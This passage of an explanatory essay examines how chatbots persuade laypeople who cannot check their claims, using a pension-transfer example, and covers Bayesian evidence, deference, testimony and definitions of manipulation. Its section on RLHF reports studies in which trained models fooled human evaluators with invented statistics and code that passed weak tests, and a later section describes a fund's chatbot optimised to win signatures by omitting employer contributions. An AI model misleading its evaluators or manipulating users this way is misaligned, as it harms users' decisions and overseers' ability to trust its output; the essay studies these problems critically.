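| 12 | 8.9 to 1 | 90% |
| 30 | 237 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 37 | 851 to 1 | 99.9% |

Each claim has only a small effect on the listener's confidence. The first raises it from 50% to about 55%, but thirty-seven claims, the average number in the 2026 experiments, would leave her almost certain.

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If ten of them rest on the fund's good performance over the past decade, they are one piece of evidence, and she should not multiply by 1.2 ten times.

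It also assumes that she would have been less likely to hear these claims if moving were wrong, which is the more serious mistake. Suppose the chatbot would have found thirty plausible claims for moving whether moving was right or wrong, and could have found thirty for staying just as easily. Then the list is equally likely in both cases, so the correct multiplier for the whole list is 1, and Ruth's belief should stay at 50%.

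That applies only to the number of claims. If Ruth can assess one of them, she may still learn something from it, even though the chatbot chose it to support a conclusion. For example, written confirmation that her employer would pay into the new fund would remove a serious objection to moving, no matter who pointed it out or why.

The number of claims is evidence when it depends on which side is right. Suppose that a determined persuader can find thirty plausible claims for 90% of true conclusions but only 30% of false ones. Ruth should then triple her odds once for the whole list of thirty, which raises her belief from 50% to 75%. If the same persuader tries hard and can't reach thirty, her belief should instead fall from 50% to 12.5%, because that happens with 10% of true conclusions and 70% of false ones, which makes the odds 1 to 7.

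The number of considerations is also informative if the speaker reports everything relevant on both sides. An impartial adviser might find thirty considerations in favour of moving and ten in favour of staying. If all forty were independent and worth 1.2 each, the ten would cancel ten of the thirty, and the remaining twenty would justify a belief of about 97%. But Ruth would need good reason to think the adviser hadn't left anything out.

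In the past, people may have done fairly well by judging a case by its length. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn this rule because the strong messages they come across tend to be longer and more detailed. A friend who can give thirty reasons for a pension transfer has probably spent some time looking into pensions. A chatbot can write thirty reasons for or against the transfer in seconds, so a user can infer much less about the strength of the case from its list.

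Real listeners seem to be much more cautious than the first calculation implies. At the rate of 0.30 points per claim from the political experiments, thirty-seven claims would correspond to a rise of about eleven points. A rise from 50% to 61% would require each claim to multiply the odds by only about 1.01. The comparison is rough because those experiments measured agreement, not probability. But if people do count claims, they must give each one very little weight.

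### Training AI systems to look right

The way an AI answer is written can make it seem more reliable than it is. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted longer AI answers more, even when the extra length did not make them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or wordy.

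Developers can build this weakness into a chatbot by accident when they train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

This process never directly measures whether an answer is true. If the people judging know the subject, their approval is usually a good guide to accuracy. But suppose they can't tell which of two answers about pensions is correct, and choose the more confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to favour confidence, and training will make the chatbot sound more confident without making it more accurate. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained using votes from the question-and-answer site Stack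 Exchange, that learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

They wanted to know whether ordinary training of this kind would mislead people even if nobody intended it to, so they trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. These participants could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for it. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

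Training made people more likely to approve the models' answers but barely improved the answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

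The largest increase on the reading task was 24.1 percentage points, and the increase on the programming task was 18.3. In the first reading condition, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work as the original models'. On the reading task they used the full three minutes with both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained version stuck to its answer and supported it with more believable inventions, including statistics, and its reasoning mistakes were harder to spot. The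 trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the evaluators thought to run, even when it failed many of the more thorough ones.

This doesn't fit the cue view neatly. These people read the arguments, and training made the arguments themselves more convincing, whereas a listener who goes by length or tone could ignore what an argument says. Invented statistics are a problem for the evidence view because they only appear to be evidence. For someone who cannot check them, they work much like a cue, making the case look strong whether or not it is.

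The programming result depends on a deliberately weak reward. Wen and colleagues had found that people usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. That imitated human judgement reasonably well, but a developer with better tests would not have to use such a weak reward. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages don't show how often current chatbots mislead people. The participants were short of time, whereas Ruth can take as long as she likes but doesn't know enough to use the time well.

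When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of answers that appeared correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This method requires someone to know the correct answers during training. It could stop a chatbot from getting the fund's charges wrong, but it can't be used to train a chatbot on whether moving would leave Ruth better off in twenty years, because nobody knows that yet.

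## The view that listeners defer to a speaker they trust

Ruth may have just taken the chatbot's word, as she takes her doctor's, without weighing its thirty claims or even noticing how many there were. This is called deference: believing something because someone you think knows about it said so. If she did defer, the quality of the chatbot's argument hardly matters, because she wasn't judging it, and the important question is whether the chatbot deserved her trust.

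Petty and Cacioppo would count a speaker's expertise as another cue, like the length of the list. Philosophers who study testimony, the beliefs and knowledge people get from what others tell them, often view reliance on expertise more favorably. Some argue that relying on someone who knows more is the most rational thing a listener like Ruth can do.

### When it is rational to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He argues that one person, B, can have good reasons to believe a statement if B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's evidence shows that A has done the work needed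 to find out, but it adds nothing to the case for the statement itself. Hardwig still thinks it makes B's belief rational, because otherwise the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how long certain particles last. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and one group spent another sixty person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

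Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson should usually not make up her own mind on questions where there are experts. She can raise objections, but the expert decides whether they are any good, and she may have to give one up while it still seems good to her. Suppose Ruth asks whether she would lose her employer's contributions, and the chatbot replies that this is rarely a problem. On Hardwig's view, she should drop the objection if the chatbot is an expert, but if it isn't, she would be giving up the one objection that could have saved her £1,600 a year.

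Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments. When experts disagree and the layperson can't tell who is best, she should suspend judgement or accept that her choice is not based on reason.

For Hardwig, experts are people who have carried out a sustained inquiry, though they can still be wrong. Ruth's chatbot may have drawn on the work of people who have studied pension transfers, but it may never have looked into her scheme. Hardwig does accept chains of deference, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, so a chatbot could link Ruth to the specialists. But he insists that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. Somebody probably has evidence on whether savers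 tend to lose employer contributions when they transfer. But nobody has evidence that settles whether this fund will beat her scheme over the next twenty years, so Ruth has no one to defer to on that question.

### Choosing whom to trust

Hardwig later described this kind of trust as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it needn't be, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for trusting that expert. He considers a novice who hears two apparent experts disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence she could use to choose between them: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Suppose a financial adviser tells Ruth to stay in her scheme, but the chatbot says she should move.

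Ruth can't judge most of the arguments directly, but Goldman thinks she might learn something from how the two sides argue. If the adviser had an answer to every point in favour of moving, and nobody could answer the adviser's points, that would suggest the adviser knew more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. In a footnote, Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

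Even the better of these two signs is unreliable with a chatbot. If Ruth pastes in the adviser's objections, the chatbot will answer each one fluently within seconds, but it would probably defend staying just as fluently if she asked. She can still catch mistakes about things she knows, even without any training in finance. If the chatbot says that her employer contributes 3% and her payslip shows 5%, she has learned something about its reliability.

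Agreement is worth more, but only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that moving is right, and let X and Y be two sources that both support it. The strength of their combined support is

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is what Ruth learns from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. The second depends on whether Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees either way, so the second bracket equals 1 and the follower adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong.

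Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that moving is right, and her chatbot would recommend moving 60% of the time if moving were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. Its recommendation raises her estimate to 67%. She then asks a second chatbot, which also recommends moving.

| How the second chatbot relates to the first | Chance it agrees if moving is right | Chance it agrees if moving is wrong | Ruth's belief afterwards |
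|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it regardless of the truth | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Partly independent | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| Independent and equally reliable | 60% | 30% | 80% |

Ruth doesn't know which row she is in. Two chatbots that learned from many of the same web pages could easily make the same mistake, and asking one chatbot the same question twice is presumably an even weaker check. Human experts share sources too, as Goldman points out, but an adviser who has read the rules of Ruth's scheme has at least one source that the chatbots may lack.

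He treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a qualification shows that established experts examined someone and were satisfied. Published tests, such as those from Which?, are the closest thing a chatbot has, but Ruth may learn less from even an up-to-date score than from a human qualification. People who pass an exam on pensions have usually studied much more than the questions that came up, and examiners rely on this when they test only a sample. A chatbot that does well on the sample may have odder gaps in its knowledge.

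Interests seem to be the chatbot's best category. An adviser who earns a fee for arranging the transfer has a reason to recommend it that the chatbot lacks. To show how much money can matter, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Ruth should find out who runs the chatbot, because if it belongs to the private fund she should treat its advice as a sales pitch. However, Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, which outsiders find hard to detect and which make agreement within the field less informative. Training chatbots on human approval could produce such a bias, because it makes them tend to sound right regardless of who gains from the transfer.

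That leaves track records, which he thinks may be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't judge an expert's current answers may still be able to judge past ones, because a question that only experts can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. Only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. People who know nothing about air conditioning can likewise tell whether a repair worked.

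Ruth won't be able to check the answer to her main question for twenty years, but she can check the answers to smaller ones as soon as she rings her scheme. She could ask the chatbot ten factual questions about the scheme and compare its answers with what the scheme tells her. Questions about exact figures would be the best test, because a charge of 0.9% is much harder to guess than a yes or no. Ten right answers would give her good reason to trust the chatbot on an eleventh question of the same kind, but little reason to trust its judgement of whether to move. In principle, a chatbot's track record could be far more informative than any human adviser's, because it answers so many people, but somebody would have to follow those people up and publish the results.

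Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can make good use of evidence such as debate performance or agreement among experts. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He also thinks it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent enough, because good scientists constantly rely on each other and the right amount of reliance varies between fields. A biologist who accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust is doing nothing wrong, but people who reject mainstream climate science call similar reliance among climate scientists groupthink.

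Levy concludes that people mostly use these criteria to extend trust from sources they already have to new ones, so the criteria help people who already trust reliable sources. Ruth can use Pension Wise and Which? to assess the chatbot if she already trusts them, but if she starts by trusting the friend who likes the private fund, the same method may lead her to choose that fund. This is a serious problem for judging arguments and agreement, but it seems less serious for simple track records, because Ruth doesn't need to be an expert, or know one, to compare a figure with her own payslip.

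### Vigilance

Psychologists disagree about how carefully people choose whom to believe. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal showing whether it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they hear automatically and reject it only afterwards, if at all.

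Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, think these experiments show very little, because the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When another team used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They consider this vigilance compatible with trust, though not with blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide only because everyone pays some attention to everyone else, and they watch more closely if someone seems drunk or aggressive.

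Sperber and colleagues argue that the main danger in believing others is dishonesty. Other people make mistakes about as often as we do, and they know things we don't, so if error were the only risk, we would do well to believe them quite freely. But a speaker who wants to produce some effect on a listener does best to say whatever will produce it, whether or not it is true. If listeners had no defence against this, they would be better off ignoring what people said. Because people do listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be reasonably good at adjusting their trust.

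Hugo Mercier, one of them, has since argued at length that people are much less gullible than many fear. According to McKenna's summary of the evidence, propaganda and marketing usually have little or no effect on attitudes, because people look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. McKenna therefore thought it far from obvious that AI would ever be much more persuasive than humans. That forecast is now out of date, since AI systems clearly out-persuaded elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. But these results don't refute Mercier. Unlike a leaflet, an AI system can answer objections, and a listener who changes her mind after getting good answers may still be vigilant.

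A more direct worry is that people developed their vigilance among other people, and a chatbot may show few of the signs that make them suspicious. If a stranger pressed Ruth to move her savings, she would be suspicious and wonder what he stood to gain, but a chatbot has no obvious reason to care what she does. A human adviser who is unsure may also pause or look uncomfortable, whereas a chatbot's tone comes from its training and can stay just as confident when its answer is wrong. A chatbot can write that it is unsure, but this is useful only if it does so more often when it is wrong.

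Reputation works differently too. McKenna considers the argument that human persuaders have something at stake, because they either believe what they say or need to look as if they do. An AI system will argue for nearly any conclusion on request, like the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue either side for a fee. He points out that having nothing at stake can also be an advantage, because people often lie when they have a lot to gain. That is fair, but a stake also gives a speaker a reason to be careful. Bad advice could lose the adviser a client, and perhaps several of the client's friends, while one disappointed saver in 2046 won't do much harm to the reputation of the company behind the chatbot.

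Even a vigilant listener can have trouble with arguments. According to PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a summary of one of his lectures, Sperber sees argument as a way to persuade listeners who distrust the speaker, because they can still judge whether the argument is sound. When they can't judge it, the speaker can use it to impress, seduce or intimidate them, and Ruth's thirty claims could have any of these effects.

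### Whether trust explains the experiments

In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, an AI system that told people they were wrong without giving evidence or reasoning was much less persuasive than usual. So people did not generally accept the conclusion just because an AI system stated it. They may still have deferred to it on the premises. Someone who would never accept "your theory is false" on a chatbot's word might accept its account of an engineer's report, and then work out for herself that the theory can't be right.

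People with fairly low trust in AI also changed their minds in those experiments, though less than others did. But general trust in AI is a crude measure. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that researchers should find out how each person pictures the chatbot before the conversation starts. One user may think it draws on all available knowledge, and another that it recites what a company wants people to hear. If the first user changes her mind and the second doesn't, researchers who ignore this difference could credit the arguments with an effect that came partly from trust.

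Wardle and colleagues analysed published transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments for the reasons people gave for resisting. Some accused the chatbot of being naive. One participant thought it took anything in writing as the truth, and another complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". These people were vigilant, but they doubted the chatbot's judgement more than its honesty. The quotations show that such resistance happens, but not how common it is. Vigilance can also go wrong, since nearly all the claims that a fact-checker examined in those experiments were true.

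### Whether a chatbot can give its word

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reject the assumption made so far that the chatbot is a speaker whose word Ruth might take. They combine the widely held view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. Brandom holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, so the speaker becomes answerable for giving reasons, accepting what follows from the statement and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who cheerfully announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, hasn't really asserted it. If machines can't be responsible for anything, they can't assert anything either, and what they produce isn't testimony.

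Sparrow and Flenady think that AI output gives people a reason for belief only when a human being vouches for it, and they call the lack of anyone in a position to do so the testimony gap. They think the output is like the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which has been trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red and is always right. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't told her so. The person who vouches for AI output doesn't need to understand the machine's inner workings. It may be enough to have watched the machine over time and found it reliable, if others have grounds to respect that person's judgement. But if the answer turns out to be wrong, the fact that it came from the machine is only an excuse.

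Their critics reject different parts of this. Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, accepts that standard theories rule out testimony from machines, but traces this to assumptions philosophers made with only human speakers in mind. Sparrow and Flenady mention a 2021 book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that, unlike them, treats AI output as having meaningful content. Sparrow and Flenady also admit that their explanation of why machines can't be responsible is controversial. They think ideas like remorse and punishment make sense only for beings with expressive faces and bodies. A reader can reject this explanation and still accept the rest of their argument, which requires only that machines aren't full moral agents.

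The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Two people could write identical texts after quite different thinking, and the post argues that readers care about the thinking as well as the words. If an adviser writes "I would leave it where it is", Ruth learns that someone has considered her position and come to a view. According to the post, a chatbot can produce the same sentence without that thinking, so people shouldn't share AI text as if someone had written it.

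The dispute makes less difference to Ruth's evidence than it may seem. The parrot is not a witness, but anyone who knew it was reliable would be sensible to believe that something red was there. Similarly, if Ruth knew that the chatbot got charges right 99% of the time, she would have an excellent reason to believe the figure of 0.4%, whether or not it counted as testimony. But she would have no one to hold to account if the figure were wrong.

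Whether chatbots can testify may matter more for where Ruth should start. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to, even if they know nothing about the speaker. If chatbots can testify, Ruth could claim that entitlement and start by believing her chatbot. If a chatbot is more like a measuring instrument, she needs some evidence that it works before she relies on it.

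A listener can lose even the entitlement Burge describes, as Goldman's example shows. A driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears someone nearby calling out the make and colour of each passing car, and it is reasonable for him to believe the speaker. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Ruth would be in the same position if she found out that the chatbot had never seen her scheme's rules. She should then stop relying on what it says about her employer's contributions and ring the scheme.

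## Whether persuading someone who cannot check is manipulation

Suppose Ruth signs the transfer form and learns a month later that she has given up £1,600 a year in employer contributions. She may well feel that the chatbot manipulated her. But it changed her mind with arguments, most of them true, and people usually recommend argument as the alternative to manipulation. Whether the chatbot manipulated her depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers have proposed several incompatible definitions.

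Whether Ruth is being manipulated also depends on where the thirty claims came from. She could see the same claims in two versions of the chat. In the first, she uses an ordinary chatbot whose makers don't care what she does with her pension. It leaves out the employer contributions because it has no information about her scheme. In the second, the private fund runs the chatbot. The fund tried out hundreds of replies on earlier savers and used software to keep the ones after which the most people signed. Fewer people signed after replies that mentioned employer contributions, so the software dropped those replies. Nobody at the fund has read the replies or decided to hide anything.

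Calling either chat manipulation would not settle whether it was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered, since it might be justified when an interrogator uses it to get a terrorist to reveal where a bomb is. A more common view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but other considerations can defeat or outweigh that presumption.

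### Bypassing reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason altogether is too narrow, because it excludes guilt trips and exaggerated sales pitches. The clearest example that fits the definition is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy Coke without any thought. Neither of Ruth's chats would count as manipulation under this definition, because she compared two charges and drew a conclusion.

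Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers a looser version, on which manipulation either bypasses people's rational capacities or subverts them. He imagines a doctor who has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment and wants her to turn it down herself. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she refuses. Both statements are true, and she thinks about what he tells her, but the wording stops her thinking from serving her aim of living as long as possible.

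Ruth's reasoning may have gone wrong in a similar way. If the sheer number of claims swayed her, both chats exploited a weakness in how she judges a case, but they probably didn't if she was weighing the charges and returns. On this definition, whether the chats manipulated her depends on what changed her mind, which psychologists disagree about.

Gorin also rejects the looser version, because manipulators often need their victims to reason well. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and truths you can easily verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told you was true and you had good reason to trust him, but if you later read about the plan in his journal, you would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

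In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that voters don't. She adopts whatever other policies poll well, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if those policies were right. Some readers will see this as ordinary democratic politics. The case of the planned lie is more convincing, although one could object that only the plan was manipulative, not the individual pieces of advice. Gorin explains both cases by saying that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and that sometimes a good reason works best. If he is right, the fund can't defend its chatbot just by showing that all thirty claims were true and relevant.

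The definition also covers too much. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously thinking it over. If bypassing conscious thought were enough for manipulation, Ruth's doctor would manipulate her every time she took the doctor's word for something.

### Hidden influence

In a 2019 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially influential, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In their account, the victim isn't conscious of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become aware of it.

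Klenk notes that this leaves open what has to be hidden. It could be the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological process involved, or the way the message came about. Ruth can see that the chatbot is arguing for a transfer. In the fund's version, though, she doesn't know that software chose these replies because they brought in signatures, and she would struggle to find out. If that counts as hidden influence, the fund's chatbot manipulated her and the ordinary one probably didn't.

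This definition is awkward for listeners who can't check, because so much is hidden from them. A pension trustee would immediately notice that the reply left out employer contributions. If that omission counts as hidden influence, the same reply could manipulate Ruth but not the trustee. That may be acceptable, since some people are easier to manipulate than others. But an honest adviser whose reasoning Ruth can't follow also influences her in ways she couldn't easily become aware of, and it would be absurd to call that manipulation.

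The best-known objection is that a lot of manipulation is open. Parents know that a teenager is nagging them for a phone, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Klenk mentions an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and buyers who recognise the trick. Susser and his co-authors could reply that such open influence is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion, as *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reports. That reply preserves the definition, but most people would still call a guilt trip manipulative.

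Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once it is exposed, the obvious remedy is to teach potential victims to spot it, when it would be better to regulate the people doing it. Ruth would find it especially hard to protect herself by spotting manipulation.

### Trickery and pressure

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from their ideal settings, as Iago does in Shakespeare's *Othello* when he convinces Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him. Philosophers often call Noggle's view the trickery account, and it treats lying as one kind of manipulation.

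People disagree about what the ideal settings are, so Noggle goes by the influencer's own opinion of them. A salesman who sincerely believes that Ruth should move her pension doesn't manipulate her by telling her so, even if he is badly wrong. He does manipulate her if he knows that the contributions make it a bad move and keeps her attention on charges. By this standard, neither chatbot manipulated her, because the ordinary one presumably has no opinion about what Ruth ought to believe, and nobody at the fund was trying to mislead her. This is hard to accept for the fund's chatbot, because the fund set up a process to get signatures and the process worked by keeping savers ignorant.

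Werner objects that, on Noggle's account, people with terrible ideals can avoid counting as manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks it is right for her to feel afraid. He also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies and plays on people's feelings, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers their ideal state, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. Werner finds it unclear how far the account requires influencers to see things from the other person's position, and he argues that it can't plausibly settle this without considering whether their beliefs about what is ideal for that person are valid. A fund manager who thinks savers are best off believing whatever the brochure says is a similar but less extreme case.

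Other philosophers use an objective standard, defining manipulation as trying to induce beliefs, desires or emotions that really are faulty. This definition handles Egon's case, but it may also make the sincere salesman a manipulator.

Another account treats manipulation as a form of pressure. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that resisting would be unreasonable. Faden, Beauchamp and King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it but feels intimidated and agrees. Neither chatbot put any pressure on Ruth, who could have closed the window without consequence. But most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. Iago can manipulate Othello without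 it, and the chatbots could still have manipulated Ruth in some other way.

Some philosophers combine the two accounts and define manipulation as trickery or pressure. That covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives the victim a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets her to act against her better judgement. But some kinds of pressure don't seem to induce a mistake. A parent who gives in to a child's nagging for a phone may have sensibly decided that it is worth buying one to have a quiet evening.

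Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, says no such definition will work. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear cases, in which one person operates another like a machine. Signs of manipulation include exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency and effects that the target doesn't want. Both chats had an effect that Ruth didn't want, but the fund's chat was also less transparent and came from a process designed to produce signatures, so it is closer to the clear cases.

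### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account fits the fund's chatbot much better. In a short blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that earlier definitions look for something manipulators do, such as deceiving people or hiding their influence, when what matters is that they don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. They want to have a particular effect on someone and choose whatever means will achieve it, which may include giving good reasons. Klenk calls this the indifference view.

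The definition has two parts. First, the influence must have a goal, which excludes accidents. The goal can be a conscious intention or simply a function, as when a cancellation page full of obstacles serves to keep customers subscribed. Second, the aim of revealing reasons must not explain why the influencer used these particular means.

This suits systems optimised for an effect. In Klenk's example, YouTube's "watch next" feature selects videos that will keep people watching, regardless of whether they have any reason to watch them. He also describes software that tests several designs for a web page and automatically installs the most successful. The winning design can be manipulative even if the owner only wants more sales and never intends to trick anyone.

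The fund's chatbot works in the same way. Each claim is in the reply because savers who read it tended to sign, so on Klenk's view the chatbot manipulated Ruth even if every claim was true. The fund might reply that good reasons get people to sign. Sometimes they do, but the software would have kept a photograph of a smiling pensioner instead if that had got more people to sign.

An earlier paper, Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, uses this kind of "what if" to define manipulation more formally. An influencer who fails either of two conditions is manipulating:

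1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer had chosen a method, it would have revealed reasons to the listener.

The fund fails the first condition, as the photograph shows. Klenk added the second for listeners like Mr Spock, the logical character in *Star Trek*, supposing that only written proofs can influence him. Every available method then reveals reasons, so someone who uses proofs for bad ends passes the first condition. But that person seems to pass the second too, because the proofs do reveal reasons. An adviser who sincerely tries to explain investment risk to Ruth but doesn't improve her understanding fails the second condition, even though the adviser isn't indifferent. Klenk's 2024 definition avoids both problems because it depends only on why the influencer chose the method.

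Klenk explains revealing reasons as making someone more likely to respond to the reasons there are. An accurate source can do that for Ruth even if she can't verify what it tells her or distinguish a real reason from an apparent one. A speaker can also reveal reasons through pictures or emotion, so the view doesn't require everyone to rely on unemotional argument.

It is harder to say whether the ordinary chatbot manipulated Ruth. If its makers trained it on human approval, it may make thirty confident claims because people like such answers. But people often approve of answers because they are informative. Klenk admits that his view may imply that all generative AI is manipulative, which would not help distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a large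 difference as a sign of manipulation. A reply with that aim would surely have told Ruth to ask whether her employer would pay into the new fund. But a large difference could also come from ignorance, and the ordinary chatbot didn't know her scheme's rules.

The view may also cover too much human behaviour. Klenk agrees with Noggle that dressing up for a job interview isn't manipulation, and uses the example to argue that not all influence between persuasion and coercion is manipulative. But applicants choose a suit for its effect, and it tells the interviewer very little about how they work, so they seem to be manipulating by Klenk's definition. He could accept this, since he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong and allows that lovers may manipulate each other innocently. In that case, calling the fund's chatbot manipulative isn't yet much of a criticism, and we would need to explain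 why people shouldn't treat savers the way applicants treat interviewers. One explanation is that interviewers know applicants dress to impress them.

Klenk allows influencers to be self-interested. A company can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without caring about everyone who walks past. So the fund may want Ruth's money, as long as it picks its claims because they show her why she should move. Good intentions don't rule out manipulation. A friend who frightens Ruth out of a bad transfer with whatever story works is manipulating her, even if it's for her own good.

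### Leaving out a relevant fact

An adviser can also give Ruth nothing but sound arguments, honestly believe the conclusion and still manipulate her. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. Suppose the adviser thinks that moving is right for Ruth because Ruth will soon be leaving her job, so the employer's contributions hardly matter. She suspects that Ruth would attach too much importance to them and decides not to bring them up. This meets Breakey's five conditions:

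1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a conclusion.
2. She believes that the conclusion is true and justified.
3. She knows of a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves the fact out because she fears it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

An adviser who knew that the lost contributions made the transfer a mistake would fail the second condition, but only because she would be doing something worse.

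Breakey thinks rational manipulation wrongs people in three ways. The people manipulated haven't consented to it, and it would stop working if they knew about it. It treats them as unable to weigh evidence. It also makes a decision about their own lives for them. The adviser could be wrong about which facts are misleading, since people tend to overrate their judgement. Even if the adviser is right, Ruth ends up with a belief she can't defend. When a colleague mentions the contributions, she won't know why they don't matter, and she may stop trusting the adviser altogether.

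One could object that listeners are responsible for what they believe and can always look for more information. Breakey answers that they don't know what information they are missing. Someone who feels pressured or flattered can pause and think again, but that won't help Ruth, because her reasoning is sound.

This matters most for people who know little about the subject. Breakey doesn't count it as manipulation to leave out a fact the listener already knows, because the listener can raise it herself. A pension trustee who knows the facts the adviser left out could therefore hear the speech without being manipulated. Ruth knows too little to raise most of what the adviser might leave out.

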